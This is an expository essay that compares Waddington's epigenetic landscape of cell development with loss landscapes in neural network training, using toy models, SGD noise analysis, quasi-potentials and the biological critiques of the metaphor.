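# Waddington's epigenetic landscape as a picture of neural network training

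## Waddington's picture and the terms of neural network training

The epigenetic landscape is a picture of how the cells of an embryo become different from one another. The British embryologist Conrad Hal Waddington (1905–1975) published its best-known version in his 1957 book *The Strategy of the Genes*. It shows a ball, which represents a cell, at the top of a hillside. Below the ball is a valley that forks repeatedly on the way down, so the ball can end up in any one of several valleys. Each of these represents a mature kind of cell, such as muscle or nerve.

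Some researchers use the same picture for artificial neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers in small steps to reduce the network's errors. People who train networks often describe this as going downhill on a "loss landscape". The two landscapes may be the same sort of thing, and a network may settle into one way of solving its task much as a cell settles into being muscle. Whether this is right depends on what the ball, the height and the valleys stand for in each case.

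### The ball and the valleys

Waddington developed his hillside picture in stages. According to the reference article *Epigenetic Landscape*, his 1940 book *Organisers and Genes* contained a diagram of branching tracks and John Piper's sketch of a river flowing down into a delta. The 1957 drawing added depth, which let Waddington show how firmly development keeps to its course.

The lowest line of each valley is a normal course of development. Waddington called it a chreode, from Greek words for "necessary" and "path". The ridges on either side show how much disturbance development can absorb. A ball knocked partway up a steep bank rolls back down. He used the word "canalization" for this tendency to reach the same outcome despite disturbances. Near a fork, however, a cell has what embryologists call competence, which means that a signal from outside can push it into either branch. Once the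 ball has high banks on both sides, the same signal has no effect.

A third word, homeorhesis, is less familiar but important to the comparison with training. Waddington used it for a developing embryo's return to its course after a disturbance. Homeostasis is the return to a steady state, as when a body regains its normal temperature, but an embryo is always changing and has no steady state to return to. A network that ends with the same error rate after a disturbance is therefore weaker evidence of homeorhesis than one that returns to the same path.

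The hillside has two slopes that are easy to confuse. The slope across each valley keeps the ball on its course, while the long slope from top to bottom represents the progress of development. The surface can also change. A companion drawing, which *Classification of transient behaviours in a time-dependent toggle switch model* reprints beside the first, shows genes pulling on it from below with ropes.

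### A network with two parameters

The smallest network that has valleys, a ridge and a fork takes a number x, multiplies it by a, and multiplies the result by b. Its output is abx. The numbers a and b are its parameters, or weights. Suppose the right answer is always x itself, so that the product ab ought to be 1. For inputs of size 1, a standard measure of the error is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)².

This is the loss. If a and b are the two directions of a map and L is the height above each point, the result is a loss landscape. Real networks have the same kind of surface over far more directions. In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Both count as tiny, yet they had about 50,000 and 3 million parameters.

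Gradient descent is the basic training method. At the current point, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises most steeply, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats this many times. If training starts at a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the product is 0.05, which is much too low, and the gradient is (−0.095, −0.475). A step one tenth as long as the gradient leads to a = 0.5095 and b = 0.1475, and the loss drops from 0.451 to 0.428.

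Computing the gradient over all the training data takes a lot of computation, so in practice each step uses a few randomly chosen examples, called a batch. This is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Suppose half the examples in the little network's data call for a product of 0.5 and half for 1.5. The average landscape is the one above, raised by ⅛. But a batch of one example pulls the product towards 0.5 or 1.5, never towards 1, so the point jitters around the bottom of the valley instead of coming to rest there. Unlike the jitter from shaking a tray of marbles, this jitter is always at right angles to the valley floor, grows with distance from the centre of the map, and vanishes at a = b = 0.

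A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one moment of training, here a pair of numbers with a step count. Checkpoints are the main record of how a network developed, and they provide the data for developmental interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this research field as studying how a model's internal workings and abilities form during training.

The map is parameter space, and function space is the set of input-output rules that the network can compute. The settings (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1) are different points on the map, but each makes the network return its input unchanged, so they are a single point in function space. For this network, function space is only a line, because only the product ab affects the output.

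### Minima, saddles, basins and forks

A minimum is a point from which no small step leads lower. On this surface, every point with ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss, and these points form two curves, one where a and b are both positive and one where both are negative. The curves are the floors of two valleys, and each floor is level along its length. Researchers call the presence of such level directions degeneracy.

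The centre, a = b = 0, is a saddle. The slope there is also zero, but the loss, which is ½ at that point, falls in both directions along the line a = b and rises in both directions along the line a = −b. A ball released exactly on the line a = −b rolls into the saddle and stays there. A ball released anywhere else ends in the valley on its own side, given small enough steps. The line a = −b is therefore a ridge, and the two halves of the map are basins, which are sets of starting points that lead to the same place.

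Motion near a saddle is slow. With the same step size as before, the loss of a run that starts at a = b = 0.01 falls by less than 1 per cent in the first 20 steps, but is below 0.01 by step 60. The loss curve shows a plateau and then a sudden drop, although the rule of motion never changed. A run that starts at a = b = −0.01 has the same loss curve but ends in the opposite valley.

An attractor is a state to which a system returns after small disturbances. A ball pushed up the bank rolls back to the level valley floor, but a ball pushed along the floor stays where the push left it, so the floor as a whole is an attractor but no single point on it is. Weight decay, a common training technique, adds a small penalty for large weights. If the penalty is 0.05(a² + b²), each floor tilts towards a single lowest point, at a = b = 0.95 or a = b = −0.95 to two decimal places, and both points are attractors.

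The last term, bifurcation, means a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states as some outside condition varies. Suppose the weight decay stays the same but the task varies, so that the right product is some positive number c instead of 1. While c is below 0.1, the surface has one resting point, a minimum at the centre. As c passes 0.1, the centre turns into a saddle and two minima move away from it, one on each side. The surface itself changes, whether or not a ball moves. A run that leaves the saddle on a fixed surface also "forks", in that it ends in one of two valleys, but this is not a bifurcation because the surface stays the same. Waddington's drawing does not distinguish this kind of fork from a bifurcation.

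### Matching the parts

The table sets out the correspondences that the comparison with training relies on. The last column is deliberately strict.

| Part of the drawing | In a developing cell | Proposed counterpart in training | What would make the match literally true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | The state of one cell | The network's current parameters | The parameters alone fix the next step, apart from chance. Training methods that carry over momentum from earlier steps need a larger "ball". |
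| Height | Not defined in the drawing | The loss | Each state has one height, whatever route led there, and the slope sets the direction of motion. |
| Valley | A chreode, the normal course of development | A course that many training runs follow | A run that leaves the course returns to it, and does not merely reach the same loss by another way. |
| Ridge | What keeps a cell from switching fate | A rise in loss between two basins | Every route between the two solutions climbs, and the solutions on either side behave differently. |
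| Branch point | A moment when a signal can decide a cell's fate | A saddle, or a bifurcation | Runs arrive together and leave for lastingly different outcomes, and a nudge matters more there than later. |
| Downhill motion | Progress towards a mature cell type | Falling loss | Every step follows the slope, with no sideways circulation. |

Even the two-parameter network meets only some of these conditions. Its height is well defined, and plain gradient descent follows the slope by construction. Its ridge is a true barrier, because any route from one valley to the other passes through a point where a or b is zero, and the loss at every such point is ½. But (1, 1) in one valley and (−1, −1) in the other give the same function, whereas the valleys in Waddington's drawing lead to different kinds of cell. The biological equivalent would be two valleys that both lead to muscle. Separate basins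 in parameter space are therefore not evidence of separate outcomes, which have to be identified by comparing the functions the network computes.

### What the surface is a surface of

People use the word "landscape" for at least three different objects, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from sliding between them.

The surface just described is called a *loss surface*. Its horizontal axes are the network's weights, and its height is the loss on a chosen dataset. Anyone with the network and the data can compute the height at any point.

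An *inferred surface* is built from observations of a system's behavior. Once a noisy system has settled into a steady pattern, one can record how often it visits each state and set the state's height to minus the logarithm of that frequency. A state visited ten times as often as another then lies about 2.3 units lower. *Learning the Energy Landscapes of Dynamical Systems via Energetic Variational Optimal Transport* (2026) uses this method to build a Waddington landscape with three wells from a model of a small gene circuit. Such surfaces are called quasi-potentials. The toggle-switch study contains another, for two genes that activate themselves and repress each other. Its horizontal axes are the concentrations of the two proteins, it has two attractors with a saddle between them, and its steepness follows the flow at each point.

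Waddington's own figure is a *schematic drawing*, which has no defined axes. *Global View of Bionetwork Dynamics* (2009) notes that he explicitly offered the landscape as a metaphor. *Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics* (2016) points out that a picture of a surface has three dimensions and height uses one, which leaves two for the activity of genes. Such a drawing can show only two genes, so it cannot be a graph of a cell with thousands.

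A network can have both a loss surface and an inferred surface, and the two may differ. They agree in one idealised case. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes a result in which the randomness of SGD acts like added noise, and the parameters settle into a distribution where the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−L/T), with T a measure of the noise. The inferred surface, minus the logarithm of this probability, is then L/T plus a constant, which is a rescaled loss surface. But real SGD noise varies from place to place. In the two-parameter network, every batch gives exactly zero slope at the centre, so a run that started there would never leave, and the formula does not account for this trap. A network can therefore be in a deep valley on one surface but not on the other.

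### Which comes first, the surface or the motion

The most fundamental difference between the two cases is whether the surface or the motion comes first. A network's designer chooses the loss, and the training rule uses it to determine how the weights change. A cell's state changes because genes switch one another on and off and proteins accumulate and decay, and nobody specified a height for the cell to reduce. If there is a surface, a biologist has to infer it from these changes.

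When a single number describes the state, one can always treat smooth motion as descent on some surface. Fassoni (2026), in *Stochastic gradient descent on the epigenetic landscape*, points out that this is not always possible with two or more numbers. For example, the state of a cell that grows, divides and starts over goes round a loop. If the motion were downhill all the way, the cell would return to its starting state at a lower height than before, and a surface cannot have two heights at one point. For this reason *Chreode* (2026), a computer model of cell development named after Waddington's word, has a rotational term alongside its downhill term. Biologists call the steady circulating part of such motion flux.

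According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), SGD can sustain persistent currents after the loss has stabilised, so networks, like cells, can circulate as well as descend. But a network's loss surface exists independently of the motion, which gives researchers a known slope against which to measure how far a training run departs from straight descent. For a cell, the slope is part of what the biologist is trying to find out. Fassoni also describes a further limit on inference, which is that a static snapshot of a cell population cannot distinguish a region where cells are unusually noisy from one where the barriers are low.

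### Who has compared training with the landscape

Researchers who apply Waddington's landscape to neural networks do not all use the ball to represent the same thing. Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023), in *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, study a single small network that classifies handwritten digits. They treat each of its many internal memories as a separate ball, and aim to make the analogy a rigorous equivalence. Hoogland and colleagues treat the whole network as the ball and ask whether training has developmental milestones that correspond to features of the loss surface. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, are more interested in steering training, and compare changes in the training data to morphogens, the chemical signals that guide a cell towards its fate.

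Fassoni reverses the comparison and describes cells as performing stochastic gradient descent on Waddington's landscape. He means this in what physicists call the Langevin sense, a downhill drift with an explicit noise term. The randomness in training algorithms comes instead from sampling the data. Fassoni asks readers to treat the likeness as an analogy, not as evidence of a shared mechanism.

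## How biologists have used and criticised the picture

Waddington wrote in *The Strategy of the Genes* that his hillside "cannot be interpreted rigorously", and he offered it to people who, like him, found comfort in "some mental picture, however vague" (quoted in the University of Edinburgh's *Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, 2012). Biologists, historians and philosophers have since disagreed about whether he was too modest. Much of their disagreement recurs when people draw landscapes for neural networks.

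### From a railway yard to a hillside

Allen (2015), in *Compelled by the Diagram*, traces the image to a photograph in Waddington's 1935 book *How Animals Develop*. The photograph shows a railway yard where wagons go over a hump and run downhill, while sets of points sort them into sidings. Waddington compared an embryo to a set of these wagons. Like the landscape, the yard has branching paths and downhill motion, but a wagon that leaves its track does not return to it.

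By 1939 Waddington had replaced the railway tracks with valleys, though he described them only in words. He thought that all of an animal's genes together shaped every course of development, whereas a set of railway points suggests a gene that acts at only one junction. He therefore likened the genes to the geological structure that moulds a valley. He compared a gene with its main effect at a fork to a mass of intruding rock that turns the course down a side valley.

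In Waddington's 1940 book, John Piper depicted the landscape as a river, which runs down every branch at once, much as an embryo makes many tissues at once. But Waddington's text describes a system that strays up the side of its valley and then returns to the bottom, and Allen points out that water does not leave its bed in this way. Waddington drew eggs rolling down a moulded surface in 1956 and a single ball in 1957. The change let him show recovery from a disturbance, because a ball can roll up the side of a valley and back, but a ball cannot divide to follow several branches.

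Fusco, Carrer and Serrelli (2014), in *The landscape metaphor in development*, report that Waddington took the idea of a biological landscape from the geneticist Sewall Wright, by way of the biochemist Joseph Needham. Wright's "fitness landscape" of 1932 showed populations climbing towards higher reproductive success. It illustrated equations he already had, but other biologists went on to use it without them. Waddington based his landscape on experiments on embryos, and researchers with more mathematics supplied equations for it decades later.

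### Neglect and return

The landscape was nearly put into equations during Waddington's lifetime. In the late 1960s he organised a series of meetings in Italy, where he met the mathematician René Thom and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. Kauffman was simulating large networks of genes that switch one another on and off, and he proposed that the networks' attractors were cell types. Waddington began to describe a chreode as an attractor stretched out in time. But Pisco, Fouquier d'Hérouël and Huang (2016), in *Conceptual Confusion*, say that this line of thought was forgotten as molecular biology rose, because molecular biologists preferred to trace each trait to a single gene or pathway. Meanwhile "epigenetics", Waddington's own word, acquired a second meaning, the chemical marks that cells add to DNA and to the proteins that package it.

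Waddington's image has lasted longer than the theory behind it. Nerlich (2019) writes that one of his landscapes became a meme while two others were largely forgotten. Baedke (2013), in *The epigenetic landscape in the course of time*, thinks people exaggerate how much Waddington was neglected. He agrees that mainstream biology was slow to adopt Waddington's work, but finds the images used in fields as different as stem cell research and cultural anthropology.

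Biologists returned to the landscape with stem cell research and systems biology, the study of how many interacting molecules behave together. They could now measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Pisco and colleagues report that, in such measurements, cells on different trajectories converge on the same stable pattern of gene activity, as expected if valleys exist. Biologists also used the picture as decoration. Fusco and colleagues cite a journal commentary that used a landscape to present an experiment, although the paper reporting the experiment never mentioned landscapes.

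### A guide, a sketch or a mistake

The most modest defence is Waddington's own, that the picture helps people think. Allen gives a good example from the years when Waddington drew development as branching tracks. Waddington drew the effect of a fruit fly mutation that makes a leg grow in place of an antenna as a change to a forking track. One can change such a drawing by bending the branches beyond the fork or by moving the fork itself. Waddington proposed both as hypotheses about what the gene does, and Allen suspects that the diagram gave him the idea.

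Even critics accept part of this defence. Fusco and colleagues grant that a landscape shows some things that a plot of trajectories hides, such as the overall direction of development and the stability of each resting state. In *Unifying Theories in High-Dimensional Biology* (Bauer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), the physicist Kabir Husain uses Waddington's landscape as an example of how living things find their way through a space too large to search at random. In *Introducing the epigenetic landscape into middle-years biology teaching*, Ingram (2020) wants pupils aged 11 to 16 to learn it. The weakness of the defence is that a guide to thought explains nothing in particular. Stern (2000) makes this complaint in *Conrad H. Waddington's contributions to avian and mammalian development, 1930-1940*, and adds that Waddington knew it.

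Pisco and colleagues go further and treat Waddington's landscape as a first sketch of a real quantity. They argue that a cell's pattern of gene activity cannot change freely, because genes regulate one another. In their account, the gene network drives the cell towards one of a limited number of self-sustaining patterns, or attractors, which are the cell types. Because gene activity is noisy, one can also compute a quasi-potential, which assigns a height to each pattern. Attractors are defined only locally, but a shared scale of height lets biologists ask which of two cell types is more stable and how hard it is to get from one to the other. Waddington had already noticed that tissues are sharply distinct and that intermediates are rare, which is what attractors would produce.

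Fusco and colleagues compare Waddington's hillside with a surface that Wang and colleagues computed in 2011 for a model of cell differentiation, and the two behave differently. On the computed surface, a stem cell can rest in a hollow instead of starting to roll, and its path can begin to fork while it is still there. The cell does not take the steepest way down, and if it reverts to the earlier state, it goes back by a different route. Wang and colleagues wrote that the landscape "is no longer a metaphor". That is a fair description of their surface, but it does little to support Waddington's drawing.

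The philosopher Melinda Fagan (2013) argues in *Leaping from Waddington’s landscape* that, by the standards of stem cell research, these mathematical accounts re-describe the idea of a stem cell without explaining it. For instance, saying that a stem cell sits in a shallow basin with several exits may be only another way of saying that it can become several things. She allows that the description could help explain something if researchers tied it to experimental results and existing models of cell development.

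Other critics think the picture does harm. Fusco and colleagues distinguish models from metaphors by what they call autonomy. Researchers can study a model by itself and apply what they discover to the thing it represents, whereas a metaphor improves only when they learn more about the thing itself. Fusco and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree and put developmental landscapes towards the metaphorical end. Because readers know how a ball rolls, they assume that a surface exists for the system to descend, but for many systems there is no such surface.

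Ferrell (2012), in *Bistability, Bifurcations, and Waddington's Epigenetic Landscape*, objects to the shape of the surface. He argues that when a signal commits a cell to a new fate, a valley disappears, whereas Waddington drew one valley splitting into two. Ferrell would correct the landscape but keep it. Read and Szokolszky (2025), in *Developmental Ecological Psychology meets organicist biology*, would give up the image, which they call "too mechanical" for creatures that perceive and act. Their objection is stronger against the picture's use in psychology, where people have borrowed it to describe how behaviour develops, than against its use for cells becoming muscle or nerve.

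The position of Fusco and colleagues seems the best supported of these, mainly because it allows for the others. A landscape can be a metaphor in one paper and a model in another, depending on whether anyone has defined it well enough to study.

### Four objections and their replies

Specialists give conflicting readings of the landscape's axes and height. According to Fusco and colleagues, the biologist Jonathan Slack takes the axes to be the concentrations of all the substances in the cell. Fagan takes one horizontal axis to be time and the other to be the cell's observable character, with height as the "order of development". On Fagan's reading, the ball moves forward because time passes, whether or not the ground slopes. Pisco and colleagues respond by stipulating that every pattern of gene activity has its own point and height, and that a projection reduces thousands of dimensions to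 two while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. This works for a new surface, but it makes the companion drawing with the ropes harder to interpret because, as Fusco and colleagues note, the ropes stand for gene products, which are already the axes of the surface above.

The long slope causes a different confusion, because it makes a maturing cell's usual loss of potency (the range of cell types it can still become) look like a physical fall. Fusco and colleagues cite a 2009 review of stem cells that interpreted height as free energy. Pisco and colleagues, though enthusiastic about the landscape, say that this is wrong. A living cell constantly takes in and uses up energy, so its height cannot be stored energy like a boulder's on a hill. They keep a weaker claim, that low places are those where one often finds cells. Whether stem cells are "high" in this sense would have to be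 measured. The picture also misleads about speed, because Waddington's ball would roll down a steady slope at a constant speed and stop at the lowest point, while a real marble would speed up and overshoot it.

The picture also shows a single ball, although a fertilised egg becomes billions of cells. Pisco and colleagues treat cell division as a small disturbance. The two daughter cells receive slightly unequal shares of the mother's proteins, so each starts a little way up the bank and returns to the valley floor unless the shares were very unequal. This explains well how a cell type survives division, but it does not cover how many cells a tissue has or where they go. Fusco and colleagues warn against treating differentiation as a general model for processes such as growth, movement and cell death.

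The hardest objection concerns tissues. Cells signal to their neighbours, so one ball's progress can change the ground under another. Slack's reading leaves signals off the surface and treats them as pushes from outside, which is reasonable when the signal goes one way but does not suit cells that influence each other. Ferrell finds the shape that Waddington drew, with one valley splitting into two, in lateral inhibition, where neighbouring cells compete and each suppresses the other. But this surface has to describe both cells at once, so its ball represents a pair of cells.

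### A cell or an embryo

The marble in Waddington's landscape is commonly read as a differentiating cell. In a 2025 conference abstract, *On phenotypic variation and Waddington's Landscape*, Mani attributes this reading to Francis Crick and writes that Waddington's marble stood for the whole embryo as it takes on its physical form.

Waddington's writings differ on whether the marble stands for a whole embryo or part of one. In 1935 he compared the embryo to a set of wagons, so a single wagon can only be a part of it. In 1940 he wrote about parts of embryos, but in a caveat in 1957 he called the landscape a picture of "the developing embryo". Fusco and colleagues conclude that the marble can be any developing system, which fits these passages better than either narrower reading.

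What a valley represents depends on whether the ball is a cell or a whole embryo. A cell can become muscle or nerve, so these can be separate valleys. An embryo makes both, so its valleys must be different ways for the entire body to turn out. The published figure *Waddington's “Epigenetic Landscape”* shows this second kind of surface. The ball is an organism, its genes determine the shape of the ground, and the valleys are outcomes such as left- or right-handedness. Identical twins start on the same surface but can end in different valleys. For embryos in general, Mani treats it as an open question what the basins and axes are, and how time comes out of the motion.

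### Two versions of one machine learning paper

Machine learning has seen a similar change of framing. Hoogland and colleagues opened the first version of their transformer study, from February 2024, with Waddington's landscape. They looked for developmental milestones both in the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of degeneracy near a solution, and in the shape of the path that the network's outputs trace through function space. At some milestones this path turns sharply or curves as if around a fixed point, which they took as evidence for a simple large-scale landscape "in the sense of Waddington".

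In the later version, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from degeneracy and use the LLC alone to divide training into stages. They cite Waddington only alongside Thom, as background from the study of nonlinear dynamics. They call their evidence preliminary and leave it to future work to establish whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in the network.

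The paper lost little by this. Its stages occur in a single sequence, so it had used Waddington's milestones but not his branching paths. Other researchers can also estimate degeneracy and disagree about the result, because it has a mathematical definition.

### Questions for a drawing of training

The biologists' arguments suggest several questions for anyone who draws a training landscape.

- What do the two horizontal axes leave out? A loss landscape resembles Wright's picture more than Waddington's, because the function comes first and the drawing second. It therefore has Wright's problem, that a surface in three dimensions can misrepresent one in thousands. The later paper by Hoogland and colleagues warns that a random slice through a loss landscape will very probably miss the level directions.
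- What is the ball, and what else could it have become? One language model can learn both grammar and arithmetic. If the ball is the whole network, these skills are no more rival valleys than muscle and nerve are for an embryo.
- Does "lower" mean anything besides lower loss? Waddington's ball has fewer options the further it rolls. A falling loss does not show that a network has become harder to redirect, which needs a test of its own.
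- Does the network move like a ball? Plain gradient descent slows as the ground levels out and stops at the bottom, roughly as Waddington's marble would. Training with momentum is closer to a real marble and can overshoot.
- Where are the ropes? The training data and the objective hold a loss surface in shape. A drawing without them cannot show what happens when they change.
- What would count against the picture? If a skill appears suddenly, it is easy to say afterwards that the network entered a valley. A claim about competence, that a certain disturbance diverts the run before that moment but not after it, could fail.

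## When a potential surface exists for cells and for SGD

In most systems, part of the motion can circulate, so they don't behave like a ball rolling downhill. Water going down a plughole moves both inwards and round, and a height can account only for the inward motion. Biologists can still compute a surface for such a system by using random noise. The same method works for SGD, but the surface it produces can look quite different from the loss.

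### From a noisy motion to a surface

Let x be the state of a system, written as a list of numbers, such as the activity of each gene in a cell or the weights of a network. In a short time dt the state changes by

dx = F(x) dt + noise.

F is the drift, the average push at x. Suppose the noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction, and let D measure its strength. Let P(x) be the probability density of finding the system at x once it has reached a steady state. The quasi-potential is U = −ln P.

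A steady P does not mean that everything has stopped. The flux J at a point is the net traffic through it. Drift contributes FP to this traffic, and noise contributes −D∇P, because it spreads the system from crowded places to emptier ones (∇P points in the direction in which P rises fastest). Since ∇P = −P∇U, dividing J = FP − D∇P by P and rearranging gives

F = −D∇U + J/P.

The first term is descent on the surface, and the second is the part of the drift that the surface doesn't describe. Zhou and Li (2015), in *Realization of Waddington's Metaphor*, distinguish two cases. If J is zero everywhere, a condition called detailed balance, the drift is pure descent on U. Otherwise, the system keeps circulating even in its steady state, and they regard this as the more common case in biology.

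A small whirlpool shows how much the surface can leave out. Let the state be two numbers, and let

F = −x + wRx,

where R turns an arrow through a quarter turn and w sets the speed of rotation. The term −x pulls the state towards the centre. The rotation only carries it round circles on which P is constant, so it has no effect on P, which is proportional to exp(−|x|²/2D) for every w. The surface is therefore always the same round bowl, U = |x|²/2D plus a constant. The split gives −D∇U = −x and J/P = wRx, so all the rotation is in the flux.

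Without noise, a ball in this system moves straight to the centre when w = 0. When w = 2π, it makes one full turn in each unit of time, while its distance from the centre shrinks to 37 per cent of what it was. When w = −2π, it turns the other way. From the bowl's shape alone, we can tell where the ball is likely to be, but not which of these paths it takes.

*Quasi-potential landscape in complex multi-stable systems* (Zhou, Aliyu and colleagues, 2012) shows that the surface can even rise along the path that the drift produces. In a simplified cell cycle, for example, the state might move round a ring, always in the same direction but ten times more slowly on one stretch. If there is little noise, the state spends ten times as long on each bit of the slow stretch, so U is about 2.3 units lower there. Nothing holds the cell on this stretch, since the drift points the same way all round the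 ring, but on a drawing it looks like a valley that the cell has to climb out of on every lap.

In *Towards a mathematical framework for modelling cell fate dynamics*, Vittadello, Diaz and colleagues (2025) say that some processes fit a potential surface poorly, including cell cycles and daily rhythms. They would replace the landscape with random dynamical systems, a general theory of random motion that does not assume a surface. *Approximate Bayesian computation for inferring Waddington landscapes from single-cell data* accepts the same limitation but keeps the landscape, and uses the word "quasi-potential" to signal that the description is approximate.

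Another definition of height removes the false valley. In the theory of Freidlin and Wentzell, the height of a state is the least effort that noise must supply to carry the system there from an attractor. With D = 1 the effort along a path is

¼ ∫ |dx/dt − F|² dt.

Moving with the drift F takes no effort, and moving against it takes more effort the further the motion departs from F. If F is the downhill slope of some surface V, the least effort needed to move uphill equals the rise in V. Zhou and Li show that D times U approaches the height defined by this least effort as the noise becomes very weak. Moving around the ring takes no effort, so every point on the ring has the same height.

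For the whirlpool, the height is again a round bowl, |x|²/2, but the definition also gives the path out that needs the least push from noise. This path spirals outward, turning in the same direction as the inward spiral. The inward path in reverse would turn the other way, so the system leaves by a different route from the one it came in on, even though the bowl is round.

These heights are most accurate when noise is weak, but the steady state is then least informative about several cell types at once. Zhou and colleagues point out that jumps between attractors disappear as the noise does, and P then describes only the attractor the system is in.

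### Two surfaces for one genetic switch

Biologists often try out these constructions on the two-gene toggle switch. If x and y are the activities of the genes, a standard equation for the first is

dx/dt = a xⁿ/(Sⁿ + xⁿ) + b Sⁿ/(Sⁿ + yⁿ) − kx,

and the equation for y is the same with x and y exchanged. The first term is self-activation, the second is production that y can shut off, and the third is decay. S is the level at which a gene starts to have an appreciable effect, and n sets how abruptly the effect comes in.

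This drift is not the slope of any surface. If it were, a small rise in y would change the drift of x by the same amount as an equal rise in x changes the drift of y, at every point. In these equations, y's effect on the drift of x depends only on y, and x's effect on the drift of y depends only on x, so the two effects cannot be equal everywhere.

To build the 2011 surface that Fusco and colleagues compared with Waddington's hillside, Wang and colleagues add noise to the switch and take −ln P as the height. Xu, Zhang and Wang extend this work in *Exploring the Mechanisms of Differentiation, Dedifferentiation, Reprogramming and Transdifferentiation* (2014). They vary the strengths of activation and repression, which gives surfaces with one to four valleys, and compute the most likely paths between valleys. The flux pulls these paths away from the saddle, which explains why the routes out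 and back differ. They also find that flux can be the main cause of a change of cell type even when the surface does not slope towards the new type, which fits poorly with the landscape picture.

In *A deterministic map of Waddington's epigenetic landscape for cell fate specification*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and Andersen (2011) build their surface without noise. They start the switch at many points and use its equations to follow the path from each. At each small step they lower the height by the squared speed times the time taken, so every path runs downhill by construction. This gives the drop along each path but not its starting height. They therefore assume that paths to the same attractor end at the same height, and that neighbouring paths to different attractors start at the same height. Interpolating between the paths then produces valleys and ridges.

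To test the surface, Bhattacharya and colleagues simulated 1,000 noisy cells in a version of the switch with three attractors, starting all the cells in one outer valley. When they made the genes respond more abruptly by raising n from 2 to 10, the ridges on the surface grew higher and fewer cells had escaped by the end of the simulation. The attractors stayed about the same distance apart, so distance did not explain the change.

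The two kinds of surface agree, apart from a scale factor of D, when the drift is a pure gradient, but differ when it rotates. In the whirlpool, the surface of Bhattacharya and colleagues has height (1 + w²)|x|²/2 because the speed includes the sideways motion. Their bowl is therefore ten times as deep at w = 3 as at w = 0, although noise carries the system out to any given distance equally often in both cases. Zhou and colleagues object that this surface represents neither stability nor the rates of jumps between attractors. The objection about stability seems too harsh, since the height falls along every noise-free path. They are right about the rates, and the simulations show only that height and escape varied together in this one switch.

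The surface without noise is more practical to compute for large gene networks. Zhou and Li note that the computation needed to solve directly for P grows exponentially with the number of dimensions and becomes impractical at about four. Beyond that, biologists have to simulate the system for a long time or simplify its equations. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend their method for larger networks because it is still possible to follow individual paths in them.

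### How noise distorts the surface

We have so far assumed that the noise is equally strong everywhere, but in a cell its strength usually varies, because the randomness of chemical reactions depends on how many molecules are present. A −ln P surface then reflects the noise as well as the drift.

Suppose a state is described by one number, x, and a drift of −x always pulls it towards zero. Suppose also that the noise is strongest in the middle, with D(x) = 2/(1 + x²), and that the size of each random kick depends on where the state is just before the kick. The steady-state density is proportional to (1/D) exp(∫F/D dx), where F is the drift, and it peaks at x = 1 and x = −1. The surface therefore has two valleys with a hill between them, although the drift's only resting point is at the top of the hill, x = 0. The strong noise keeps pushing the state out of the middle, and the state stays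 longer where the noise is weaker.

Coomer, Ham and Stumpf (2022), in *Noise distorts the epigenetic landscape and shapes cell-fate decisions*, make this point with simple models of cells. They find that noise can change qualitative features of differentiation and limits what biologists can learn about gene regulation from single-cell measurements. According to the University of Melbourne's *A new study explores the role of noise in shaping cell decisions*, noise can fill in valleys, move valleys and the ridges between them, and even change the number of distinct cell types. The number of valleys in a −ln P surface can therefore differ from the number of attractors the genes would have without noise.

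*Molecular noise modulates transitions in the cell-fate differentiation landscape*, a follow-up by the same research group, finds that the paths noisy cells take between valleys differ substantially from the least-effort paths of the noise-free theory. Noise can also be part of how differentiation works. In the model of *Noise-Driven Differentiation via Gene Frustration and Epigenetic Fixation* (2026), noise moves cells out of a weakly stable state while a slow epigenetic process makes the new states more stable.

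### SGD near a minimum

On average SGD follows the slope of the loss, but the noise from its batches differs in strength between directions.

Close to a minimum, let x be the displacement of the weights from it. The loss is approximately ½xᵀHx, where H is the curvature matrix, and the average push is −Hx. Let C be the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, which records how strongly the batches jostle each weight and how far they push pairs of weights together. If η is the step size and is small, SGD behaves roughly like the noisy motion above, with ηC/2 in place of D. Its steady state is then a bell-shaped cloud of weights. The covariance Σ of the cloud satisfies

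HΣ + ΣH = ηC,

and the quasi-potential is U = ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The flux vanishes only if the drift −Hx equals −(ηC/2)∇U, which means that HΣ = ηC/2. Since C is symmetric, HΣ must be symmetric too, and this happens only if H and C commute (HC = CH), meaning that the noise and the curvature share principal directions. If they do, Σ = (η/2)H⁻¹C and SGD has no circulation near this minimum.

If they do not, SGD circulates. Take two weights with curvatures h₁ and h₂, and let C₁₂ measure how far batches tend to push both weights the same way. The strength of the circulation is proportional to

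ηC₁₂(h₁ − h₂)/(h₁ + h₂).

The circulation requires both a difference in curvature between the two directions and lopsided noise that couples them. Unlike in the whirlpool, where the drift itself rotates, the drift here only points downhill, so a run without noise would not rotate about the minimum.

Even without flux, the quasi-potential can have a different shape from the loss. Suppose the loss is a narrow valley, with a curvature of 100 across it and 1 along it. Noise of equal strength in all directions spreads the weights into a cloud ten times as long as it is wide, like the valley. But if C = cH for some constant c, the noise is strongest in the steep direction and exactly offsets the steepness. The cloud is then round, with Σ = (ηc/2)I (I is the identity matrix), and so is the quasi-potential. The formula exp(−L/T) from *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks*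 fits only the first of these two cases.

Proportional noise can arise naturally. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, and those probabilities are accurate, C equals H for batches of one example. The probabilities that trained networks give are only approximately accurate.

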